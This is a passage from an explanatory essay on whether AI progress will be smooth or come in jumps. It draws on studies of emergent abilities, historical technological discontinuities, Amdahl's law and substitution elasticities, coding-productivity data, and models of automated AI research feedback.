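Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones dependable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt, but fewer when both were given enough attempts. This suggests that the original models already had most of the ability but rarely succeeded. The experiments used fairly small open models,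 so the results may not apply to the much heavier training that leading companies do now. The distinction matters little to users, because a correct answer that turns up once in 200 attempts is useless unless someone can recognise it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had earlier debated whether jumps of this kind are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply.

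Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in reply, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most such jumps come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit sum right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 6 percent of the time. Raising its accuracy to 90 percent per digit raises that figure to about 66 percent. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth rise. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that strict scoring could hide gradual progress.

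The reply explains the jump, but the jump is still real, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The reply also doesn't cover every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value, and then improved, even under a continuous scoring rule. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that some jumps are predictable. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the pattern to forecast when ordinary models would acquire it. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

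### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in the history of technology, in about 21 areas from bridge spans to explosives. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened at once.

| Type of jump | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|
| Worth ten years or more | 20 of 38 (53%) |
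| Worth 100 years or more | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Worth 100 years or more, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 of 38 (32%) |

Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons, produced all the jumps in the last row. These large, clear jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the trends. The chance of one occurring in a given trend in any given year was about 0.1 percent.

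The group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is at best an upper limit for technologies in general. A LessWrong post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, covers a less selective list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. If a closer look confirmed a third of those, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which the post suggests may still be too high.

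A method can transform a field without producing a jump worth ten years of progress, the threshold AI Impacts used in its study. The study found no such jump in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, also fell short of the threshold, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. In speech recognition, the improvement that Seide and colleagues reported was worth roughly seven to nine years of progress at the pace of 2000 to 2004.

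Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger after a stall. A rise from 80 to 90 percent counts as 100 years of progress if the score had been gaining 0.1 points a year, but as one year if it had been gaining ten.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case like Bar-Hillel's. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor near that limit in an unexpected class of ceramics, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. The rate of progress changed with this jump, as it often did with others. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. But a jump can also precede a long plateau. After the Egyptians built the tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for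 nearly 4,000 years.

### Smooth progress, jumps and stalls

In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated which of these patterns advanced AI will follow. Christiano expects a roughly smooth curve. He thinks that when many people are working hard to improve something valuable, they find the easy gains early, and a slightly worse version usually exists before any impressive one. Yudkowsky expects jumps because he thinks general intelligence depends on insights researchers still lack, and that finding them may suddenly make a system far more capable.

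Critics of both objected that progress could also hit a major obstacle and level off for years. Christiano agreed that lulls are easier to produce than spurts, because a slowdown in investment is enough to cause a lull, while a spurt is difficult once investment is too high to grow quickly. Yudkowsky's view also allows for lulls, since nobody can plan when an insight will come, and he felt that progress from 2018 to 2020 had been slower than in the previous three years. But he also expects transformative AI to arrive before AI has a large effect on the economy. That is hard to reconcile with a long plateau at a high level, which would give companies time to put AI to use.

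The history of speech and translation supports the critics. Both fields had years of little progress that don't fit well with either a smooth curve or a series of jumps. Funding also fell in both, which fits Christiano's explanation.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities for one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's side of their broader disagreement, since he had given the outcome roughly twice the probability that Christiano had.

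AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for expecting a sudden jump in progress. One is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare. The group found no argument strong enough to raise its estimate of the chance of a jump much above the low historical rate, but it considers the question open.

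### Does AGI need a new paradigm?

Some critics of current methods think the missing part lies outside language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, favours systems that learn how the world behaves, for example from video, over systems that predict words. Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. People often infer from such views that AGI must be far away.

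In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts their premise for the sake of argument but rejects the inference. He applies Lindy's law, which estimates the wait for another advance from the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for another advance as large is nine years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about three. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, which gives a median of sixteen years and a 25 percent chance within about five. He adds that the next method would spread quickly, because companies already own the computers that took years to build up after the transformer.

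The estimate is only as reliable as the landmark dates it uses. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, but only a two-year gap before reasoning models in 2024. He also assumes that one more advance would be enough for AGI. If it needs two, the chance of having both within five years is much smaller.

He also argues that companies already have other proposals and would try them within a few months if scaling stopped working. Speech recognition partly supports this, since neural networks were an old idea when they ended the slowdown there. But researchers took most of a decade to end it. AI today has far more people and computers than speech recognition had in 2005, which should shorten the search, but finding a solution in a few months would require working more than ten times as fast.

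*A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, argued the opposite with checkable predictions. It predicted that no known line of progress would lead to AGI, and that reinforcement learning would not carry over well to work whose results are hard to verify. It guessed that a different approach would turn up in 5 to 15 years. METR's later finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding fits the prediction about verification. The post's claim that agents were hardly better at staying on course than in the GPT-3.5 era has held up poorly. The time horizons METR measured had already grown from minutes to about an hour when the post appeared, and they reached at least 16 hours in 2026. The post also doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and conceded that if it did, the other predictions might fail too.

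The dispute is hard to settle because the word "paradigm" is vague. Someone who said in 2022 that language models needed a new method could count reasoning models as that method, while someone else could count them as the old models with more training.

### Signs that a jump is near

A jump is hard to predict from the record score alone, but progress in methods that don't yet hold the record sometimes helps. Until 1919 ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could fly far enough, so their speed didn't count towards the record. The first to cross non-stop was about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace points out that people could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles, because rocket speeds were climbing faster than aircraft speeds and a rocket with enough range had to be very fast.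 In speech recognition, Seide and colleagues cut errors by a third using deep networks of a type that had cut them by 16 percent in earlier work.

Partial success is another sign. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents complete a fifth of a set of long tasks but earn more than half the marks when partial work counts, so a moderate gain in reliability could greatly raise the completion rate. Similarly, if a model solves a problem once in many attempts, training may be able to make that success routine. Sorting the failures by cause also helps, because their number can fall suddenly if they share a few causes, but probably not if there are 200 unrelated ones.

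Nobody has measured how often these signs mislead. People found the well-known examples by looking back from a jump to what preceded it, so the examples leave out promising methods that went nowhere. Neural networks for speech looked promising around 1990 but took another 20 years to overtake the older method.

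## What solving part of the work does to the rest

A benchmark score gives the last 20 points the same weight as the first 20, but in paid work the last 20 usually matter more. Suppose every job at a translation agency takes 100 hours of staff time, and a program then does 20 hours of that work. Each job now takes the staff 80 hours, so they can finish 1.25 times as many jobs a year. If the program improves until it does 80 of the original 100 hours, each job takes the staff 20 hours and they can finish five times as many as they did without it.

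This is Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that rwallace cited against sudden leaps. If a share p of the work becomes instant and the rest doesn't change, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Output, by Amdahl's law | Output if cheap work can partly replace the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.56× |
| 40% | 1.67× | 2.8× |
| 60% | 2.5× | 6.25× |
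| 80% | 5× | 25× |
| 95% | 20× | 400× |

Going from 80 to 95 percent saves only 15 hours a job, but it quadruples output. If the share rises by ten points a year, output grows by two-thirds in the first four years, triples in the next four, and quadruples in the year and a half after that. Someone counting finished jobs would see little progress and then a leap, even though the program improved at the same pace throughout.

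The formula also implies that improving four-fifths of the work can raise output at most fivefold if the last fifth stays the same.

### What the formula assumes

The share p refers to working time, which can differ greatly from the share of cases solved. Suppose a program handles 800 of 1,000 sentences, and each of the other 200 takes a translator five times as long as each of the 800. The program then saves 44 percent of the translator's time, and output rises 1.8-fold. It would rise fivefold if all the sentences took equally long.

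The formula also assumes that the automated part takes no time. Suppose checking the program's work takes an editor a tenth of the time the automated part used to take. At 80 percent, a job then takes 28 hours instead of 20, and output rises 3.6-fold instead of 5-fold. At 95 percent, output rises 6.9-fold instead of 20-fold, so checking reduces the gain most when the program does nearly all the work. The unsolved part can also grow in other ways, for example if lower prices attract harder documents.

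A less obvious assumption is that people whose work is automated can do the work that remains. If only the agency's patent specialist can do the last 20 hours, automating the first 80 cuts the wage bill but doesn't speed up the specialist.

Finally, cheap work can often replace some of the expensive kind, but the formula assumes it never can. For example, the agency could have the program produce 50 versions of a hard sentence and pay the specialist only to pick one. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If one kind of work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, and people respond by using half a percent more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. Amdahl's law assumes an elasticity of zero. In a standard economic model with an elasticity σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where p is the automated part's original share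 of costs. The last column of the table uses an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no limit, because enough cheap work can make up for any shortage of the other kind.

### More code, but few more releases

Software development offers a good test because developers record each stage. They save changes in bundles called commits, ask colleagues to check them through pull requests, and publish releases for users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier.

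| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The 180 percent rise in commits includes fully autonomous agents, but the 30 percent rise in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that these agents can't publish releases, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with 30 percent. If Amdahl's law were the whole explanation, writing code would have made up about 40 percent of the work behind a release.

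Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. At that value, even unlimited automation of coding would produce only a limited gain in releases. They also found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either the extra apps are poor or people have trouble finding them, and the data don't distinguish between the two. The release count is also a flawed measure because it gives large and small releases equal weight.

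*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the study's preferred estimate is that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting the tools at only 14 to 18 percent, and the higher figure isn't statistically significant.

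Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers later reversed about the same share of pull requests as before, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly drop, but this measure misses slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

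So a company can relieve a bottleneck by automating it or by accepting less scrutiny, and counting pull requests doesn't show which it did. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of the tools also rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Davidson's model: from 20 to 100 percent

Automating part of AI research can make the rest easier to automate, because the AI systems it produces can do some of the research. By contrast, translating more documents does little to improve the translation program.

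Tom Davidson modelled this process in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates how long AI will take to go from performing 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing all of them.

The calculation resembles dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's central guess for the distance was a factor of about 10,000, with wide uncertainty. If the tasks were spread evenly over that distance, each further 20 percentage points would multiply the effective compute needed by ten.

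The speed depends on growth in spending and improvements in chips and algorithms. As AI takes over more tasks, it accelerates research on chips and algorithms, which increases the speed. Other parameters determine how much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest, as in the elasticity column above. Davidson's median estimate for the whole passage was about three years.

The answer is similar at current growth rates, even without feedback. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together, these make effective compute grow 15-fold a year. The table shows how long the passage would take at that rate, with no growth in compute, and with algorithmic progress at double its usual pace.

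| Effective compute needed for 100%, relative to 20% | Algorithms only (3× a year) | Compute and algorithms (15× a year) | Algorithms improve twice as fast (45× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12.6 years | 5.1 years | 3.6 years |

In the middle row, doubling the pace of algorithmic research saves only one year, while losing the growth in compute adds five. The size of the gap, which nobody knows, matters as much as either change.

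### Criticisms of this kind of model

The first column may be too optimistic. Models that multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency imply that better algorithms can fully replace missing compute. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that much past algorithmic progress helped mainly in very large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. If this formula were accurate, progress would then stop without more compute, and automating research wouldn't restart it.

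*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, criticizes a later group of models, including one by Davidson and three co-authors. These models treat improvement as continuous, so they leave out the time it takes to design, train and start using the next system. The essay calls this the *generation time* and shows that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If generations take six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many fit into a year, but at most 12 fit if each takes at least a month. This makes the most extreme forecasts less likely, but it doesn't point to a plateau, because growth can still be faster than exponential.

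Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, object to measuring the state of research with a single number. They compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but reach only part of the way up the tree. If agents can reach a share λ of the possible improvements and people do nothing, the share still on the tree after effort x is

λe^(−rx) + (1 − λ)

where r is how fast agents find apples. With λ at 0.8, the agents quickly approach 80 percent and then stop, however many the company runs. This is a real plateau for one generation of agents. A new model that reaches 95 percent of the way up would clear three-quarters of what remained.

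Because the agents are cheap, a company should use them first and then go back to paying people. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new model to bring a burst of progress, followed by a return to the human pace, though frequent releases would make overall progress look smooth. Progress would sustain itself only if each generation improved the next by more than it had gained over the last. That depends on how many improvements are within the agents' reach.

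Some experiments are consistent with this. Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11 percent. In a public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, a new optimization method from human contributors cut training time by 21 percent, while two improvements made with AI cut it by about 1 percent each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1 percent gain in the contest took people roughly 16 hours, and that AI agents have contributed little so far.

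Cunningham and Shetty estimated in spring 2026 that agents could advance such problems about as far as a week of professional work would. Elsewhere in the essay they say a month, so the estimate is rough.

### Lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the feedback to be real but inefficient. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, for three reasons.

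The research that AI can automate is narrow. Agents do well when they have a single score to improve, but a good researcher has to make many ideas work together without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. If he is right, an agent that reproduces 97 percent of a leading model's performance has done less than a tenth of the work.

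His second reason is Amdahl's law. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four agents. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The limits then become the judgement of the best researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. His third reason is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, although he considers this a small obstacle.

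Lambert supports these points more with experience than with measurement. The second point also assumes that AI won't get much better at choosing tasks. If it does, less of the work will need people, and by the same law the gains will be larger. Lambert doesn't forecast a plateau at 80 percent, since he thinks even inefficient self-improvement could produce AI able to replace most remote workers.

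### What the companies report

Most evidence on how far automation has gone comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code exaggerated the gain in releases more than any other measure in the GitHub study, so this figure is weak evidence of the pace of research.

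Anthropic's own index, a more direct measure, puts the share of research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision at less than 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. By Amdahl's law, if that 26 percent of the work had become instant and nothing else had changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require 50 percent of the work to become instant. Anthropic also reports that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way, which is consistent with this estimate. That finding is hard to compare with the rough doubling that METR's visiting researchers reported, because those researchers looked at well-specified tests, where AI does best.

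OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own count, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human help. Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from about $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 by late August. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't measure research output.

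### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

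- **The return to research:** how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. They estimate this at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of capability on research effort:** the proportional gain in effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability:** about 6.5 index points for each unit of growth in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale.

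The product exceeds 1 if each index point adds at least 15 percent to research effort. To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear and may have been zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

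The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. But if the fourfold gain came entirely in the last eight points, it would be more than 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough.

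Feedback can also speed progress substantially without sustaining itself. At 9 percent a point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another about 56 percent as large. If the strength stayed there, the total effect would be 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement. The formula has the same shape as Amdahl's law, so equal increases in strength add more to the total as the strength approaches 1. Below 1, however, the loop only magnifies growth in people and compute, and if that growth ends, progress gradually slows.

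A loop that starts above 1 may not stay above 1. Suppose training a model requires two processes with equal computing costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI gets very good at that process, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too. They also think a near-term acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check.

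Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most useful missing evidence would be a randomized trial that gave some research teams a more capable model than others and measured how much more those teams got done.
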